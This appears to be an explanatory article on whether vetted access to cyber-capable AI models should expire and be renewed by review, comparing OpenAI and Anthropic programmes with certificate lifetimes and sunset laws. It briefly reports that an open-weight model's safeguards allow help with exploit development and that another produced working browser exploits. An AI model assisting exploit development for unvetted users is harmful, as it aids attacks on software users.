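# Time-limited access to powerful AI models, renewed by review of usage

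## What an access grant is and how it can end

Time-limited access to an AI model expires on a set date unless the provider renews it. Some AI companies offer one version of a model to the public and keep a more capable or less restricted version for a small group of customers they have vetted, such as penetration testers, vaccine researchers and power grid operators. An *access grant* is a named customer's permission to use such a version for stated purposes. A *trusted access programme* is the company's scheme for vetting customers and issuing grants.

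The open question is whether a grant should run for a fixed *term* and then lapse unless a *renewal review* of how the customer used the model supports another term. As of early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which run the two leading programmes for cybersecurity, approve a customer once, keep the right to withdraw approval, and publish no end date. No other AI company appears to have published a programme with a fixed term. Most of the experience with renewal comes from statutes with an end date, professional and broadcasting licences, export licences, and security clearances.

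### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A trained model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. A company can give customers the file, or keep it on its own servers and let them send prompts and receive outputs through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The company can cut off access only if it has kept the file. A customer who has the weights can run them anywhere, remove the safeguards and pass on copies, so an expiry date in the licence would stop only those who chose to comply.

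The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane named the hosted arrangement *structured access* in a 2022 chapter for the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance. He described controlled, arm's-length interaction with a system, in which the developer restricts how people use it and prevents them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. This is much easier when the system runs in the cloud than when it runs on the user's machine. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applies the idea to computer security. It proposes *differential access*, in which developers shape who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers do. It describes three approaches that tighten as the risk rises (promote access, manage access, deny by default) and recommends giving defenders priority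 even under the tightest.

Companies vet customers who want to use models for cybersecurity because useful and harmful requests often look the same. A model that finds a flaw for an engineer to patch can also find it for someone who wants to exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason its generally available models block most cyber work. The block also affects defenders, so those who can show who they are can get separate access. This access may not involve a different model, in which case ending the grant means changing a setting. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, it described the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

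Biology raises a similar problem. A tool that predicts how readily a virus spreads helps vaccine designers but could also help someone design a worse variant. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sorts such tools into four risk levels. Users who reach a hosted tool through an API meet the requirements one level below those for the full model, because the host can monitor use and keep the guardrails in place. At the highest level, a user who wants the full model must have a specific project that requires it, while an API user needs only a credible reason. Higher levels require stricter checks, from an institutional email address, to government identification and a publication record, to funding documents and a call to a colleague who knows the project.

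Carter and Butchello never recommend a term, an expiry date or periodic renewal. They recommend monitoring, and they suggest that high-volume users could face extra verification. The omission is a little odd at the top level, since a project with funding documents has an end, which would be a natural time to review access. The work involved may be part of the reason. They warn that developers with few resources or high staff turnover could struggle to keep up even a simple registration check over the years, and renewal would add to that work.

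### OpenAI Daybreak

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three earlier levels of access: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for penetration testing and red teaming (authorised attacks that probe an organisation's defences). The current tiers, Blue and Red, date from August 2026, as Ticong reported in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (2026).

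OpenAI now uses the name Daybreak for its whole suite of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defence: sorting vulnerability reports, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Organisations and adult individuals can apply. A Blue grant reduces refusals on several mainline models, including GPT-6 Sol, but leaves the standard safeguards on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and individuals cannot apply for it. A Red grant also reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and gives access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red.

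When an organisation applies, an outside firm runs a Know Your Business check to confirm that the company exists and is what it claims to be. OpenAI then judges whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Red customers must also enforce single sign-on, and GPT-6 Cyber normally accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects before users see any change.

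The contract terms, which still use the older name, appear in English inside OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of the application page for organisations. The customer warrants that everything in its application is true and must tell OpenAI of any material change "during the term in which TAC is used". Failure to report a change is a material breach of contract. OpenAI may, at its sole discretion, suspend or terminate access without a refund, demand further documents or assurances before access continues, or attach new conditions. The "term" in the quoted clause lasts as long as the customer uses the programme and does not set an end date.

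OpenAI's scheme for biology follows the same pattern. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants agree to supply further information before approval and "throughout the access period". OpenAI does not state how long that period is, and it publishes no schedule for reviewing whether customers should keep their access. Applicants also attest that they have their own insider-risk controls, and OpenAI gives periodic reviews of employees' access as an example.

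The provider's rights to demand assurances and to terminate already give it the legal power to run a renewal review. It could use that power at any time, but the published terms set no date for doing so.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

For about six months before October 2026, Anthropic ran two schemes side by side. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program loosened safeguards on other Claude models for vetted security professionals. All three tiers of the expanded programme include Mythos models. The limits and targets below come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

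| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

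Applicants attest to security controls, meaning they declare that the controls are in place. For Defense Access, an organisation attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds phishing-resistant authentication, accounts on the company's own domain, devices the organisation controls, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection, and Anthropic reviews each of those applications in depth with the US government.

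The upper tiers also require evidence, some of it recent. When it applies, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must produce, among other things, a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last twelve months. Anthropic publishes no requirement to provide newer evidence a year later. An administrator can also add people after approval without a fresh application, up to the seat limit, though in the upper tiers they must come from the team named in the application. A grant can therefore continue after the staff who justified it have left and the contracts have ended.

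Anthropic has broad power to end a grant, and the wording of that power has changed. A customer published Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), sent on 2 September before the three tiers existed. In it, Anthropic reserved the right to "revoke or narrow" its adjustments if activity fell outside the approved uses. An October version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, kept the power to review, narrow or withdraw a grant without any condition. The current version, which has the same title, ties the power to activity that violates Anthropic's policies, and adds that Anthropic may use it at any time and in its "sole discretion". The power to narrow a grant lets Anthropic take away part of it and leave the rest.

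None of these versions gives an end date. The October version comes closest by saying that former Glasswing members, who move to Specialized Access, need no reapproval "for current models". That wording would allow Anthropic to require a new approval for later models, though it has not committed to doing so.

### Five ways a grant ends

*Expiry* is the end of a grant on a date fixed in advance, without anyone having to act. A temporary work visa ends this way. In Anthropic's programme, Defense Access members' API keys expire, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes an expiry date for approvals.

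*Revocation* is a decision to end the grant before any set end date. Someone at the provider has to see a reason and act on it. Anthropic, for example, can remove a member that serves its own customers through a product Anthropic has not approved.

*Suspension* pauses a grant that may later be restored. For example, an organisation that exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. This doesn't require anyone to judge the organisation's conduct.

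*Loss of eligibility* happens when a customer stops meeting a standing condition. OpenAI requires individual members to have a paid plan, a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security, and at least one physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Anyone who later turns the setting off, or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, can lose the approval, and fixing the problem does not restore it. The member has to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. The October deadline checked how members log in, so a member who had misused the model for months could pass by buying a key. It resembled an expiry date in that OpenAI announced it ahead of time and access depended on it.

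A grant that names a specific model can also end when that *model is replaced*. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027. Only customers with existing approval can use it now, and OpenAI tells them to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. Every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval, so a customer faces a new check only if it wants GPT-6 Cyber. Retirement dates could therefore serve as a crude form of renewal, at least for customers who want the strongest model, but they follow the product calendar and don't depend on when the customer was last reviewed.

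Companies use these words loosely. OpenAI's help page, for example, uses both "revocation notice" and "suspended" for members whose login settings no longer qualify. For the customer, the practical difference is whether access returns once the fault is fixed. The difference matters to the provider when a grant is forgotten, because a grant with a term ends on its own, while one that can end only by revocation continues indefinitely.

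### Keys that expire and approvals that do not

An API key is a secret string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use the account. Anthropic's Defense Access accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and it will stop accepting keys altogether after 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends a replacement called Workload Identity Federation, which leaves no long-lived secret to steal. The customer's software presents a signed proof of identity from a system the customer already runs, such as its cloud account, and receives a short-lived pass.

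Expiring keys limit the damage from theft, since an intruder who copies a seven-day key can use it for a week at most, even if nobody notices. These keys do little to stop a customer that misuses the model, because its administrator can create a new one each week without explaining what the last one was for. A customer could use 52 keys in a year under a single approval, without a renewal review.

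Anthropic monitors usage for misuse and requires most members to let it store their data for that purpose. This is *continuous monitoring*, which means checking usage as it arises, without waiting for a renewal date. It may catch a good deal of misuse, but the approval remains open-ended. A reader who sees "expires every seven days" in the programme's rules could easily think the approval expires.

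### Leases

In computer science, a *lease* is permission that lapses unless the holder renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton of Stanford University introduced leases in a 1989 paper about shared file servers. Many machines in such a system keep local copies of the same files to save time. Before one machine changes a file, the server has to notify the others that their copies are about to go out of date, but a notice can get lost or a machine can drop off the network. If permission to rely on a local copy lasts indefinitely, the server must then either wait for the unresponsive machine, perhaps forever, or allow the change and risk that machine continuing to use old data.

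Gray and Cheriton gave each permission a short term, called a lease. A machine may rely on its copy of a file only while its lease runs, and must request an extension to use the copy for longer. Before the server changes a file, it requests approval from every leaseholder. If one does not respond, the server waits for that lease to run out, then makes the change. A lost message can therefore delay a change but never produces a wrong result. In the system they studied, terms of around ten seconds gave most of the benefit.

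By the same reasoning, a term limits how long access can continue after a failed revocation. If the term is *T* and the revocation message is lost at a random moment during it, the holder keeps access for *T*/2 on average and never for longer than *T*. The average is three and a half days for a seven-day grant and six months for a one-year grant. Six months is a long time to have access to a model that writes exploits, but that access still ends, whereas access under a grant with no term could continue indefinitely.

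Time-limited access seems at first to be of little use for hosted AI, because the company that revokes access also runs the server, and its decision does not need to reach the customer to take effect. There can still be delays. OpenAI allows about fifteen minutes for changes to an API project's access, and Anthropic warned in October that turning on a tier for a linked Amazon account can take some time. Neither delay would justify a renewal scheme.

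Messages from the customer to the provider are more likely to go missing than those in the other direction. OpenAI relies on customers to report changes to the facts in their application. A firm with a new owner, or one whose head of security has left, may forget to report the change or prefer not to. Under an open-ended approval, the firm would still keep its access. Under a lease, its access ends within one term unless it answers the questions again, so hiding the change would take a false statement rather than just an omission. This seems the better argument for borrowing the idea of a lease, though it stretches the original. Gray and Cheriton's server extends a lease more or less automatically on request, whereas a renewal review involves somebody's judgement, and a dishonest customer who answers on time may well get another term.

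Leases also create a new kind of failure. When the file server goes down, machines can't extend their leases, and as the terms run out they lose the use of their copies until the server returns. Work stops, though the data stay correct. After a restart, the server must still honour the leases it granted before the crash. If it kept no record of them, it must wait for the longest lease to expire before it allows any changes.

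The shorter the term of a grant, the more users lose access when the service that issues grants fails. If passes last ten minutes, an eleven-minute outage locks everyone out. If keys last seven days and expire at evenly spread times, about 1.2 percent of them expire during a two-hour outage.

People review the renewal of approvals, and the usual problem is a backlog. A thousand grants on one-year terms produce about 19 reviews a week, and on three-month terms about 77. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access were already running past their two-week target because of high demand, even with no renewals in the queue. A provider that falls behind has to decide what happens when a grant expires before its review is done. If access stops, a hospital's security team could lose the model in the middle of a break-in through no fault of its own. If access continues, every late review extends a grant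 without examination, which benefits a customer with something to hide. A provider could also move the customer to a lower tier until the review is done. Anthropic already does something similar for new applicants who ask for Red Team or Specialized Access, giving them a lower tier while they wait if they qualify for it.

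## The case for making access expire by default

The argument for expiry rests on four premises:

1. Customers, their staff, the threats and the models change after a provider approves a grant.
2. Revocation works only if someone notices a problem and acts, whereas a grant with a term ends if nobody does anything.
3. A renewal review finds things that continuous monitoring misses.
4. The harm that reviews prevent is worth more than the reviews cost, including the cost to customers who lose access by mistake.

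A provider could accept the first three and still reject expiry, because the burden of the reviews might outweigh their benefits. AI companies have published no results from renewal schemes, so much of the evidence on the first two comes from website certificates, where engineers have argued about expiry and revocation for years.

### Approvals go out of date

A TLS certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real example.com. A company called a certificate authority issues it after confirming that the applicant controls the web address, and browsers accept it until it expires. In April 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47, in stages ending in March 2029. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the change, five abstained and none opposed it. The first reason given in the CA/Browser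 Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) is that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, and those facts are more likely to be wrong as time passes.

Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, found more than nine million certificates from 2016 to 2023 that still worked although an outsider could use the key. Ordinary business changes left far more keys with outsiders than theft did. Exposed keys affected about 300 web addresses a day, while sales of an address to a new owner affected about 1,200 and moves away from a hosting company that had held the key affected 7,700.

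In an example from one of the researchers, published by the Internet Society, Mallory buys a web address, gets a one-year certificate for it, and sells the address at once. She can pose as the new owner's site until the certificate expires. Access grants would allow a similar trick, but by the buyer. Someone who could never pass a provider's vetting could buy a small testing firm that already has. Threats also change, so a tier that a provider may have designed when only its own model could write a certain kind of exploit needs review once attackers can write that exploit themselves.

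A fixed expiry date is useful because some changes at a customer go unreported. Most changes are harmless, and a provider could instead re-examine a customer only after an event such as the sale of the company or the arrival of a new head of security. This would be cheaper and is probably better for changes that the provider can see.

The provider always knows about one kind of change, the release of a new model, because it makes the release itself.

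### Whether approval carries over to the next model

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic added Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, an average of eleven weeks apart. At that pace, a customer with a one-year grant from June would use five versions before anyone reviewed the approval. Anthropic's October terms covered Mythos 5.1 "and new models moving forward". On that wording, a customer approved in October could use Mythos 5.2 a month later without applying again.

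One argument for carrying approval over to a new model is that the customer is the same. A hospital security team that deserved trust in October probably still deserves it in November, and defenders gain most from a new model in its first weeks, before attackers have anything similar. But a provider bases its checks on how much damage the model could do. A business registration and a secure login might be enough for a model that finds simple flaws, but not for one that can break into a company's network unaided. A stronger model is also more attractive to thieves, so the customer may need better security even if its intentions haven't changed.

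OpenAI comes closer to approving capabilities one at a time, because a Blue grant alone does not loosen the safeguards on its strongest models. On GPT-6 Astra, for example, Blue customers get reduced refusals only inside an organisation that also has Red approval. But OpenAI is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers generally. A new model would then start with a small group and reach a larger one without a new review of the customers who gain access.

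Ending grants at each capability step means reviewing customers when the risk increases. But somebody has to decide what counts as a step, and a provider that wants customers on its newest model has a reason to call a large improvement a small one. A provider with a thousand customers would also have to do a thousand reviews at each launch. In a year with no new model, a customer could change owners twice without a review. Fixed dates avoid these problems, but they aren't tied to how dangerous the model is.

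A provider could make each grant lapse after a fixed term and also limit it to models no more capable than the provider had in mind when it approved the customer. The customer would keep the old model while waiting for approval to use the new one, so a slow review would delay an upgrade without taking away a working tool. OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber already works like this, though without the fixed term.

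### When nobody acts

To revoke a grant, someone has to notice a problem, tell a person with authority, and persuade that person to cut off a paying customer. The CA/Browser Forum noted that certificate issuers do not consistently revoke certificates even when they know exactly which ones they must revoke and by what date.

Revocation is delayed partly because it hurts the holder. Issuers once had 24 hours to revoke a certificate after finding any of 15 kinds of problem. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) extended the deadline to five days for many of these, because a site that could not replace its certificate in time would suffer undue harm. A provider thinking of cutting off a hospital's security team would probably hesitate at least as much. An expiry date gives the customer months of notice, which makes it easier for the provider to let access end.

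Very short terms can replace revocation. ISRG's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, from the nonprofit that runs the free certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, describes certificates that contain no revocation links because they expire so soon that revoking them would make little difference.

The case against relying on revocation is weaker for AI models than for website certificates, though. Chrome and Edge do not check whether an issuer has revoked a website's certificate, as Ma and colleagues point out, so even a prompt revocation often has no effect. An AI company runs the server and can cut off access itself, but it still has to notice that something is wrong.

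Improper access can continue for a while before anyone stops it. In April 2026 a few people in a private chat group got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that they still had access about two weeks later. The case only partly supports making access expire by default. A term helps only when a problem goes unnoticed for longer than the term lasts, and neither a one-year term nor a one-month term would have ended by then.

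Renewal also risks becoming automatic. ISRG advises sites to renew six-day certificates every two or three days, which only software can do reliably. Some members of the industry worried that the software would break, and one replied at a CA/Browser Forum (2025) meeting that people fail far more often. But automatic renewal can also preserve access that should end. Ma and colleagues point out that an owner who renews a certificate by hand would stop when planning to sell the web address, but a forgotten program keeps renewing it and can leave the seller with a working key after the sale.

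Certificate issuers can handle frequent renewals because a program can test control of a web address in seconds, but deciding whether a security firm should keep access to a model that writes exploits takes judgement. If a provider renews access for anyone who clicks a button, expiry removes only customers who have stopped paying attention.

### What a review adds to monitoring

A provider that already monitors usage has good reason to doubt that a yearly review would add much. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its covered models for at least 30 days, because some misuse shows up only across many requests, and automated systems assess the stored data. Anthropic then deletes the data unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep the data longer. A reviewer at the end of a one-year term might therefore have only one month of records to read, while the automated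 systems would have processed all twelve months. The reviewer might spot something in that month that the software missed, but that is a weak reason to adopt a renewal scheme.

A review is more useful when it covers information that doesn't appear in prompts. A provider could monitor every request a customer sends and still not learn that the customer is about to move its security work to a contractor. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules*, which apply to cloud services for US federal agencies, require suppliers to provide this kind of information every three months: a list of the agencies that use their product directly, a report of any incidents or an attestation that there were none, and a description of the changes they plan for the next three months.

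Much of the benefit of renewal doesn't require reading logs, because dormant access expires when nobody asks to keep it. About 40 companies had Mythos Preview at first, and David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people inside them probably had access. Some of those people will have changed jobs since, and a thief can use an abandoned account for longer than an active one before its owner notices. A provider could get most of this benefit more simply, however, by closing any account that goes 90 days without a login.

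Identity and ownership are harder to check without asking the customer. The new certificate rules set separate limits on how long an issuer may rely on different kinds of proof. By 2029 the limit will be ten days for proof that an applicant controls a web address and 398 days for proof of the organisation's identity. An AI provider could similarly check the list of users every month and the ownership of the company once a year.

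A review can also check whether the customer still needs the access. Anthropic requires applicants for Specialized Access to describe work that they cannot do with Red Team Access. That need could end when a contract does, or when Anthropic makes the safeguards on Red Team Access more precise. Asking again each year would move some customers to a lower tier even if nobody suspected them of misuse. These checks need little more than a form and a search of a company register, so they could be worth doing even if reading the logs was not.

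### How often to review

A simple calculation can show how the cost of reviews compares with the harm they prevent. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a customer starts misusing its access at a rate of *L* per year, and the misuse does harm worth *h* per year until the provider stops it. The provider reviews every customer once every *T* years. Each review costs *c* and catches ongoing misuse with probability *d*. *L* is small, so few customers ever misuse their access.

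Reviews cost *c*/*T* per customer per year. Misuse starts, on average, halfway between two reviews, so it runs for *T*/2 before the next one. Each review that misses it adds another *T*, and the average number of misses before a catch is 1/*d* − 1. Misuse therefore lasts *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) on average, which simplifies to *T*(1/*d* − 1/2). The total cost per customer per year is

*c*/*T* + *L* × *h* × *T* × (1/*d* − 1/2).

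A longer interval saves on reviews but lets misuse run for longer. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

*T* = √( *c* / (*L* × *h* × (1/*d* − 1/2)) ).

Suppose a review costs $2,000 and catches half of all misuse, one customer in 500 turns to misuse each year (*L* = 0.002), and each of them does $5 million of harm a year. The best interval between reviews is then about 4.4 months. The total cost is about $11,000 per customer per year, half for reviews and half for harm that continues until a review catches it.

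| Assumption that changes | Best interval | Cost per customer per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 months | $11,000 |
| Reviews catch one case in ten | 53 days | $27,600 |
| Monitoring already stops nine tenths of misuse | 14 months | $3,500 |
| Wrongful lapses add $2,000 to the cost of each review | 6.2 months | $15,500 |

If nothing ever stopped the misuse, five years without a review would cost an average of $25,000 per customer per year. Reviews that catch half of all misuse would save more than half of that amount, while reviews that catch one case in ten would save almost nothing. If monitoring already stops nine tenths of misuse, five years without a review would cost only about $2,500 a year, and reviews would pay for themselves only on much longer grants. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes that a grant would otherwise last forever, but it suggests that good monitoring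 removes much of the case for full reviews.

The extra $2,000 for wrongful lapses assumes that one review in fifty cuts off an innocent customer, costing that customer $100,000. In one such case, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and asked those users to verify their identity again and reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

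The interval does not have to be exact. Because of the square root, a provider that overestimates misuse fourfold only halves the interval. With the original numbers, a one-year term would cost $17,000, and a review at each new Mythos version, about every eleven weeks, would cost about $12,700. Certificate lifetimes have no single correct value either. Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the 47-day limit, told the CA/Browser Forum that each cut brings the same kind of benefit to a larger share of certificates.

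The formula gives a 53-day interval when reviews rarely catch misuse because it assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching it. That assumption may be wrong. Reviewers might instead always recognise one tenth of misuse and never recognise the rest, because the rest looks exactly like approved work. More frequent reviews would then do nothing about the other nine tenths, and the best interval would be two years. A provider may not know why its reviews fail, and so which interval is better. Similarly, misuse that gets past monitoring is presumably the hardest to see, so a reviewer with the same records may miss it too.

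### Harm that comes all at once

The formula also assumes that misuse does steady harm for as long as it lasts, as it might if a customer secretly sold its access to criminals for months. But a customer could spend one weekend using the model to find a way into a power company's network, then go back to normal work. A review four months later might discover this, but could only prevent a repeat.

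Suppose that each burst does $5 million of harm and that one customer in 500 commits a first burst each year. First bursts then do an average of $10,000 of harm per customer per year, however often the provider reviews usage. If a guilty customer would commit another burst about once a year, its repeats do $5 million of harm a year, and the best interval between reviews is still 4.4 months. If it would never commit another, the provider should hold no reviews, unless the prospect of one would have deterred the customer from the first burst.

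Expiry can shorten a problem without making it much less common, as certificates show. Ma and colleagues estimated that limiting every certificate to 90 days would cut the time outsiders could use exposed keys by about 75 percent. But the number of certificates with exposed keys would fall by only about 1 percent, because nearly all the exposures came within 90 days of issue. Shorter access terms would therefore do little against an attacker who needs only one weekend. To prevent that kind of harm, providers must rely mainly on vetting customers beforehand and blocking dangerous requests as they arrive.

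### What expiry cannot take back

When a grant ends, the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced. Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. A dishonest customer with a list of such flaws could keep using each one until somebody else found and fixed it, which might well be long after the grant ended. A customer that has downloaded the model's weights keeps the model too.

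A customer that loses access can also turn to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best of these trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months.

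A customer who is refused access would have little trouble using these models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, allow it to help develop exploits. Price is not an obstacle either. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Epoch AI reported that a newer version, GLM-5.3, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

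Once a customer leaves for a model on someone else's computer, the provider also can't log the customer's usage or withdraw the model. Strict renewal rules might even drive away honest customers. A small security firm, for example, might settle for an open-weight model a few months behind to avoid the paperwork. The certificate issuer TWCA raised a similar concern when it abstained from the vote on the 47-day limit. In a statement that the security researcher Scott Helme reprinted, TWCA warned that some websites that failed to automate renewal might give up encrypted connections altogether.

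Even so, a lead of several months gives defenders with the stronger model time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool, and a dishonest customer that loses its grant loses the same advantage. The lead could also grow. AISI cautioned that its July results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The lag also means that refusing access matters most for the newest models. Seven months after a model's release, a customer that loses it may be able to download something about as good for cyber work. A one-year term that starts on release day therefore ends after most of the model's advantage over downloadable ones has gone. This is another reason for a provider to review customers before giving them a more capable model, even if their current terms have months to run.

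## Sunset clauses and renewable licences

A *sunset clause* ends a law, agency or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. Legislatures have used such clauses for centuries, and since 1976 most US states have applied them to their own agencies. Some of these deadlines led to a serious review, but legislatures simply postponed others.

### From Lowi to the Texas commission

In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told President Roosevelt that every federal agency should close within ten years of its creation. He thought the industries it regulated would otherwise capture it. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight" and do nothing, in a passage reprinted in *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a report for the US Congress. The political scientist Theodore Lowi revived the idea in *The End of Liberalism*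 (1969), proposing a "tenure-of-statutes act" that would end the law behind each agency after five to ten years, forcing legislators to decide again what the agency was for. Lowi later wrote that the campaign group Common Cause had innocently stolen his idea and given it a more quotable name.

Common Cause's Colorado chapter got the first state sunset law passed in 1976. Agencies covered by the law closed unless the legislature voted to keep them. Before voting, each house had to hold a public hearing and weigh nine factors, including the agency's effectiveness. According to *Sunset Laws*, a 1977 account, the agency had to prove that the public still needed it. An access grant could work the same way, with the customer making the case for renewal.

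Texas followed in 1977 and set up a permanent Sunset Advisory Commission with its own staff. The commission reviews most agencies about once every 12 years and recommends whether to keep, change, merge or abolish each one. An agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7 percent of the number reviewed, and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their functions.

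*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) covered 505 reviews in 11 states and found a higher rate of termination. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards and laws under review, or 21 percent. But 79 of the 104 were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the rate was about 11 percent, and four of the states ended none.

Reviews that close few agencies may still be rigorous, since most agencies may deserve to continue. A review can also change how an agency works. In a sample of 15 sunset reports, which Baugus and Bose call suggestive rather than scientific, seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five to renewal without them, two to abolition and one to a delay. Texas has also used short terms as a kind of probation. In 2007 its legislature continued 14 agencies but gave the Office of State-Federal Relations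 only two more years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007).

### Why some states gave up

Thirty-six states had sunset laws by 1982, but 12 of those states had stopped using theirs by 1990. McMurtry quotes a 1990 study that attributed this to the cost, the time required, heavy lobbying, low public participation, and disappointment that so few agencies closed. A single review can take thousands of hours of work, according to Baugus and Bose. The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Repeal the Sunset Law* (1981) removed the threat of closure but kept the reviews, giving a legislative committee the job of finishing them.

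In a 1992 survey, states that were happy with the sunset process had usually changed it. They reported moving their attention from small licensing boards to major agencies, putting less emphasis on abolition, and hiring enough staff to do thorough reviews. An AI provider could similarly review in depth the few customers with the most dangerous access and ask the rest only to confirm their details.

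It is unclear how much good the reviews did. The Texas commission reports savings of $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985. But Baugus and Bose cite a doctoral thesis that found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. They suggest the early reviews may have removed the worst waste and left little for later ones. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds gains where the threat of expiry is credible, and advises legislatures to avoid automatic extensions.

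Reviews can also give lobbyists an opening. In Texas, the legislature has to pass a bill to keep each agency that comes up for sunset review. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favours smaller government, complains that interest groups use these bills to expand the agencies. A customer could likewise use its renewal to ask for more access.

### Gersen's case for temporary laws

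The legal scholar Jacob Gersen defended expiry dates even though he thought the state sunset laws had been burdensome and their benefits uncertain. In *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), he points out that the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is that the temporary law lapses if nobody acts. This matters a great deal in practice because passing or repealing a law takes so much effort. Supporters of a temporary law have to work harder in the year it expires, when they must pass it again. They may have less to do in the years before, since opponents of a three-year law have little reason to fight for repeal in year two.

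His main argument is that legislators who decide in stages can use what they learned in the first stage, and that a panic that influenced the original vote has time to fade. Temporary laws are therefore most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong, as with a newly recognised risk, while a permanent law is better if that decision is probably right. A temporary approach seems to suit access to a new AI model, because the provider has to approve customers before it has seen how anyone uses the model.

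Gersen also explains that expiry could backfire, because legislators might pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and then examine it less closely at renewal. A vetting team could make the same mistake by approving a doubtful customer because the grant lasts only a year, then renewing the grant because the customer has already passed once. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

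An older argument for expiry is that it forces a debate, even when there is no new information to review. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. In the *Federalist Papers*, Alexander Hamilton argued that this would make Congress debate the army regularly and give the opposition a chance to warn the public. The army has survived every deadline since, but his argument doesn't depend on Congress ever refusing the money.

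### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed US intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages that Americans exchanged with those foreigners, and the FBI could search for them. Congress set an end date for the law, and a special court approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time.

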